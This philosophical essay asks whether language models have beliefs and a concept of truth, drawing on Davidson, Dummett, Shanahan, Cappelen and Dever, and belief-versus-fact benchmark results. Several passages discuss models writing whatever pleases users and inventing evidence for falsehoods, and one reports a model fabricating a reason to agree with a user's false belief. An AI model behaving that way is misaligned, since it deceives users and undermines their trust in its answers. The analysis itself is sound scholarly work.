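In the usual false-belief test, a child sees a puppet put a toy in a box and leave. Someone moves the toy, and the child has to say where the puppet will look. Younger children tend to name the toy's new location. But a two-year-old who says "I think the ball is under the bed" surely has a belief about the ball. In 2005 Kristine Onishi and Renée Baillargeon reported that infants too young to talk seem to understand false beliefs when the test requires no words, though Roskies notes that their interpretation is open to challenge.

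For the third row, Roskies relies on experiments that Karen Wynn published in 1992. Wynn showed five-month-old infants a toy, put it behind a screen, and then added a second toy. When she lowered the screen, the infants looked longer if there was only one toy than if there were two. Roskies takes this as surprise that the world didn't match their expectations. If that is right, the idea that things may not be as one takes them to be doesn't require language, since the infants couldn't speak.

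A longer look shows that an infant has detected something unexpected, but not that she realises she was wrong. Similarly, if Malcolm's dog sees the cat in the maple, it needs only a new belief about the cat to run there, not a belief about its old belief. Davidson could therefore deny that Wynn's infants were surprised in his sense. He would then have to say what other behaviour shows that a creature has recognised its own mistake.

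A grasp of error may show in what else a person changes after discovering a mistake. Suppose a woman believes a neighbour who says the bridge is open, and arranges to meet a friend on the far side. When she hears that it is closed, she cancels the meeting but keeps her dentist's appointment on the near side, and she becomes less willing to trust the neighbour. Besides replacing the belief, she withdraws what she had concluded from it and asks how she came to be wrong. Researchers could test a model similarly by giving it a day's plans and then correcting one statement in them. A model with some grasp of error should change the plans that depended on that statement, leave the others alone, and become more cautious about whoever supplied it.

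Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, consider an argument that no model could pass such a test. The philosopher Grace Helton holds that someone has a belief only if she ought to change it when there is strong evidence against it, and that she ought to change it only if she can. A model's weights stay the same after training, so it may seem unable to change any belief. Goldstein and Levinstein answer that models can learn from examples and corrections in a prompt. What a model learns this way is held in its activations and lost when the conversation ends, but people forget things too. They allow that only the activations, and not the information stored in the weights, might then count as beliefs.

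Unlike the animals Davidson discussed, language models have plenty of language but no shared surroundings. In next-word prediction, the mismatch is between the model's prediction and the text. Suppose a bridge is closed, but a hotel owner wrote that it is "open". If the model predicts "closed", training makes "open" more probable.

The training text also records millions of cases in which one person corrects another, and a model could learn from them how people respond to mistakes. Davidson would probably have said that reading about triangulation isn't enough and that a learner has to take part in it. Roskies gives two reasons to doubt that triangulation explains as much as Davidson thought. First, it doesn't require speech, since two creatures could respond to each other by acting. Second, a child must already see her father as part of a world outside her before his disagreement can teach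 her that there is one. If Roskies is right about the second point, people don't get the idea of an independent world from being corrected, and a model's lack of such corrections can't by itself explain why it would lack the idea.

### Dummett on the point of making statements

In 1959 Dummett compared truth with winning a game. Suppose a visitor who has never heard of games receives a complete list of the final positions in chess, each marked as a win for White, a win for Black or a draw. She could use the list to classify any finished game, but she couldn't learn from it that the players try to win. In another game with the same pieces and moves, each player might try to be checkmated, and the same list would apply. Dummett thought that a list of the conditions in which sentences are true similarly leaves out the fact that people who make statements aim to make true ones.

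Someone might sort all four cells of the bridge table correctly without knowing that speakers aim to say what is true. If she thought that people scored points for saying false things, she would have the truth condition of "The bridge is open" right but misunderstand a neighbour who told her that it was. Passing every test with dates and suppositions would therefore not show that a model met Dummett's requirement. A grasp of different circumstances is at most one of the things a notion of truth requires.

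Text seems a good place for a model to learn that people expect statements to be true, because it contains many examples of people demanding evidence, apologising for errors or suing each other for libel. An anthropologist who has studied chess players for years but never played knows what winning is and why players care about it. Likewise, a model might understand that statements are meant to be true without aiming at truth in what it writes.

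Animals can have something like the reverse. Suppose a trainer rewards a dog with a biscuit for sitting beside bags that contain explosives. The dog's sitting has the function of indicating explosives, so it is a mistake when the bag contains only fertiliser. But the dog wants the biscuit, and nothing suggests that it knows what the trainer learns when it sits. An infant who expects to see two toys is also responding to facts, but she isn't telling anyone anything. Infants and animals may still have beliefs, but Dummett's requirement excludes them more clearly than Davidson's does because it is about making statements.

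### Shanahan on what a bare model lacks

The computer scientist Murray Shanahan argued in 2024 that a bare language model, meaning the network and its weights without the system around it, has no beliefs. In one of his examples, Alice asks her friend Bob which country is south of Rwanda, and then asks a chatbot. Both answer "Burundi". Bob can check whether this is true in many ways, such as looking at a map, asking someone who knows, or arguing it out with Alice. The model underneath the chatbot computes which words are likely to follow the question.

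Shanahan compares three prompts that a model might complete: one about the first person on the moon, one about where the hobbit Frodo went after the ring was destroyed, and "Twinkle, twinkle". To a reader, the first completion is about a real event, the second is about a fictional one, and the third, "little star", doesn't answer a question. The model performs the same operation in all three cases. Shanahan concludes that some of these strings have a special connection to truth for the people who wrote or read them, but not for the model.

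He considers the objection that a network might develop something that deserves to be called belief in order to predict words. He replies that whatever mechanisms it develops, a bare model can't check its words against the world or against other speakers. On his view, a system has beliefs about the world only if it can update them using evidence from the world. An encyclopedia also contains the fact about Burundi, but we speak figuratively if we say that the encyclopedia knows it.

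Shanahan goes further when he says that a bare model's internal mechanisms can't be sensitive to truth. That is partly an empirical claim, and the truth probes count against it, though they are imperfect. A model that can't check a sentence against the world might still have learned signs that usually distinguish true sentences from false ones, as a historian learns to judge documents about events she can't observe. Unlike the historian, though, a bare model can't look for more evidence.

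His requirement also suits some subjects better than others. Shanahan accepts that the validity of an argument doesn't depend on what it is about, so a model's lack of contact with the world doesn't show that it can't reason. The same seems to apply to sums, since the thinker who knows only arithmetic checks "7 + 5 = 13" by calculating, without needing outside evidence.

Shanahan is more willing to speak of belief when a model belongs to a larger system. A chatbot that consults an encyclopedia and changes its answer accordingly has some access to a standard outside itself. Pictures are of limited help, because most systems that use them have learned only which words and images go together. Such a system may write "dog" because it has detected a kennel. It would come closer to having beliefs if it made guesses about pictures, checked them and learned from its mistakes. A robot that acts on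 what its cameras detect comes closer still, but Shanahan remains cautious about the robots he discusses because they use language for so little and didn't learn it among other speakers. He seems to think these systems lack Davidson's triangle.

### The charge of indifference to truth

A popular complaint about chatbots uses the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's distinction between lying and bullshitting. A liar tries to lead people away from what she takes to be the truth, while a bullshitter doesn't care whether what she says is true. *Going Whole Hog* (Cappelen and Dever 2025) quotes an article that says chatbots are bullshitting when they confidently state false facts, and another that says ChatGPT has "no concept of truth or falsity".

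Being indifferent to truth is different from having no concept of it. If the hotel owner has seen the closed barrier and tells her guests that the bridge is open, she is lying. If she says it without having checked, because guests like to hear it, she is bullshitting. In both cases she knows what it would be for the bridge to be closed. Frankfurt's bullshitter has the concept of truth and ignores it. A system without that concept couldn't ignore it, any more than a parrot could. So even conclusive evidence that a chatbot writes whatever pleases its users would not show that it has no notion of truth.

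### Cappelen and Dever's reply

Cappelen and Dever think that ChatGPT has beliefs, goals and understanding. They set out the case against its having the concept of truth like this:

1. A system that is competent in a language has the concept of truth.
2. ChatGPT lacks this concept.
3. So ChatGPT is not competent in any language.

They accept the first premise for the sake of argument but reverse the rest, concluding that ChatGPT has the concept of truth because it has linguistic competence. They consider its competence obvious from what it does. Asked for the capital of France, they say, it understands the question and answers it. They hold that such observations are better evidence than a theory about what models must lack.

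Several theories support the first premise. Lewis held that a language depends on a convention by which speakers are truthful and listeners trust them. Grice thought that speakers should try not to say what is false. Davidson's principle of charity requires speakers to be right most of the time. But these theories describe what speakers do, and it isn't clear that a speaker must have the concept of truth to do it. A two-year-old who says where the ball is takes part in the convention that Lewis described, though she may not know that it exists.

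The claim that ChatGPT has linguistic competence is also less secure than it looks. If competence means giving appropriate answers, ChatGPT plainly has it, but so does Block's imaginary machine that looks up stored replies. That makes the first premise doubtful. If competence includes a concept of truth, as the first premise suggests, a critic will want evidence of that concept before agreeing that ChatGPT is competent. Each side can use the first premise against the other, so it doesn't help decide between them.

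Cappelen and Dever expect some readers to feel cheated by this reply, and they add a more direct one. Critics who say that ChatGPT lacks the concept of truth seldom explain what having it involves. If deflationists are right, having the concept takes little more than accepting the instances of Tarski's schema. When asked whether it is true or false that Bergen is in Norway, ChatGPT answers "True!" It also summarizes the main theories of truth better than most people could. Critics with a richer concept in mind need to say what it is.

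That is a fair demand, but Davidson and Dummett had already partly met it. A model's correct answer about Bergen doesn't show that it would treat its own sentence as mistaken if Bergen turned out to be in Sweden. Cappelen and Dever also report that ChatGPT, when asked, said it always tries to give true answers. This is weak evidence, because a system trained to please people would write the same.

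### How a model might come to aim at truth

Cappelen and Dever think it is a mistake to conclude that a model can't aim at truth merely because developers train it to produce sequences of words. They call this the "just an X" fallacy, which is close to the redescription fallacy. Michael Jordan is a basketball player, but it doesn't follow that he is just a basketball player. To justify "just", a critic would have to show that predicting text explains everything a model does, and Cappelen and Dever say nobody knows how to show this.

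Cappelen and Dever also explain where the aim of speaking truly could come from. A frog's snapping at flies has an aim because of natural selection, and an orange juicer has one because of design. Neither account fits a trained network well, since it has no ancestors and its designers don't choose its weights one by one. But training kept settings of the weights that scored well and discarded those that scored badly. They think it would be arbitrary to accept that natural selection can create aims but deny that training can.

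The claim that the aim is truth still needs support. Cappelen and Dever argue that the people who wrote the training text mostly intended to write something true. Those millions of intentions produced a largely true body of text, and training on it produced a model whose output is largely true. They think this history gives the model the aim of tracking the truth, much as children pick up that aim from adults who speak truthfully.

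But a process can preserve truth without aiming at it. A medieval monk who knew no Latin could copy a Latin chronicle and produce a largely true book, because its author had taken care to write one. If the chronicle gave the wrong year for a battle, correcting it would count as a copying error, because the monk's aim was to match the original. Next-word prediction similarly scores a model on how well it matches existing text, whether that text is a chronicle, a novel or an advertisement. If the model took on the aims of the people who wrote its training text, it would also have acquired the aims of entertaining people and selling them things. Human ratings of a model's answers in post-training better explain how it could acquire an aim of truth, as Williams argued, although raters can reward only what they believe.

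The philosopher Emma Borg makes a related objection. She thinks that model outputs are meaningful but don't count as assertions, because their norm is plausibility and not truth. She points out that models state plausible falsehoods alongside truths and then invent evidence for the falsehoods. Cappelen and Dever reply that people are also biased and irrational, and nobody concludes from this that people don't aim at truth. They imagine aliens with perfect recall who decide that humans have no minds because humans can't remember what happened 742 days ago. This is a good reply to an objection based only on how many mistakes models make, but Borg's objection is about what makes something a mistake. A person who finds that she has said something plausible and false has failed by her own standard. To answer Borg, one would have to show that a model that says something plausible and false also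 fails by its own standard.

### Goldstein and Levinstein's more cautious view

Goldstein and Levinstein ask whether language models meet the conditions that existing philosophical theories set for representation and belief. They find strong evidence that models have internal states with truth conditions, but leave open whether models have beliefs.

One of their main examples is a small model that Kenneth Li and colleagues trained on lists of moves from the board game Othello, with no description of the board or the rules. A probe could identify from the model's activations whether each of the 64 squares was black, white or empty, with an error rate of only 1.7%. When the researchers altered the activations for a square, the model predicted moves that suited the altered board, which shows that it used this information. Later work suggests that it predicted moves using thousands of separate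 rules instead of a few general ones.

The Othello model shows that a network can learn to represent something its training data never describes. But the case is unusually favourable, because a list of moves determines the position on the board, whereas a list of sentences about a bridge doesn't determine whether the bridge is open.

To count as a belief, a representation must help to guide what the believer does. For Stalnaker, to believe something is to be disposed to act in ways that would satisfy one's desires if it were true. Goldstein and Levinstein note that some systems now write and test software over many steps, and that it is natural to describe them as having beliefs about the code and a plan for changing it. But the user sets their goals, and each session starts with no memory of the last. A small change in the wording of a request can also change what a model does. Goldstein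 and Levinstein consider this instability potentially the most serious threat to the idea that models have beliefs.

Goldstein and Levinstein suggest two replies to the objection that a model's output varies between conversations. Each conversation might involve a different agent, with its own beliefs and desires, so the differences would be no more puzzling than differences between people. Alternatively, a model might have a single stable goal, such as pleasing the user, and write whatever serves it. Its output would then vary while its beliefs stayed the same, and they say this variation would be evidence of lying.

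If the second reply is right, some of the variation might be better described as bullshitting. A system that aims only to please will write what it believes when the truth is welcome and contradict its beliefs otherwise. On this account, defending the claim that models have beliefs would support the charge that they are indifferent to truth.

Goldstein and Levinstein also ask whether a believer must label sentences internally as true or false and use those labels to decide what to write. They don't have a full answer, partly because Levinstein's experiments with negated sentences suggested that some probes had detected something other than truth.

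### Tests of belief, knowledge and fact

One way to apply Davidson's requirement is to test whether a model can distinguish what someone believes from what is true. Suzgun, Gur and colleagues did this in *Belief in the Machine* (2024) with fifteen models, including members of the GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3 families. They collected 500 true sentences from ten subjects and altered each one slightly to make it false. For example, the false version of "QR codes were invented in Japan in 1994" placed the invention in the UK. They made 13,000 questions from these 1,000 sentences.

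In some of the questions, the model only has to confirm a belief that the speaker has stated. In one, the speaker says he believes that "octothorpe" means the % symbol, then asks whether he believes it. The correct answer is yes, regardless of what the word means. GPT-4o answered no and explained that the word is a name for the # symbol. On average, the models confirmed the speaker's belief 92.1% of the time when it was true but only 54.4% of the time when it was false. They did better with beliefs attributed to someone else, at 80.7%.

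GPT-4o made the same kind of mistake about recent news. When a speaker said he believed that Geoffrey Hinton had shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics, the model denied that the speaker believed it, because it had no record of the award. Hinton had won, but even if he hadn't, the model should have accepted that the speaker believed he had.

Llama 3 70B made the opposite mistake to GPT-4o, which had used the facts to determine what the speaker believed. Llama was given a speaker who believed that a group of flamingos is called a "conspiracy" (the word is "flamboyance"). Asked whether this was true, it went along with the speaker's belief, answering yes and making up a reason to do with the birds' secretive behaviour.

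The models probably had some idea of a false belief, since without one they should have done just as badly on third-person questions as on first-person ones. Post-training may be partly responsible for the gap, because it rewards models for correcting users' errors, and a question such as "Do I believe that?" is easy to mistake for a request to check the facts. The experiment doesn't test this explanation, but one could do so by putting the same questions to base models, or by asking the chatbots to predict what the speaker will do. For example, a speaker who believes that "octothorpe" means % will type % instead of # when asked for an octothorpe.

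Suzgun and colleagues also tested whether models understand that knowledge requires truth. If James knows that the bridge is open, then it is open, but if he only believes it, the bridge may be closed. They concluded that the models did not firmly grasp this. Performance fell on some tasks in which one person knows what another knows. If James knows that Mary knows that the bridge is open, it follows in two steps that the bridge is open. The models also judged 92.1% of sentences beginning with "I know" correctly, against 85.7% of the same kind of sentence without it. People tend to say "I know" when they have checked, so a model could have learned from text to treat it as a sign of truth. A model that understood "know" would also recognise that someone who says "I know the bridge is open" on a Tuesday when it is closed doesn't know it.
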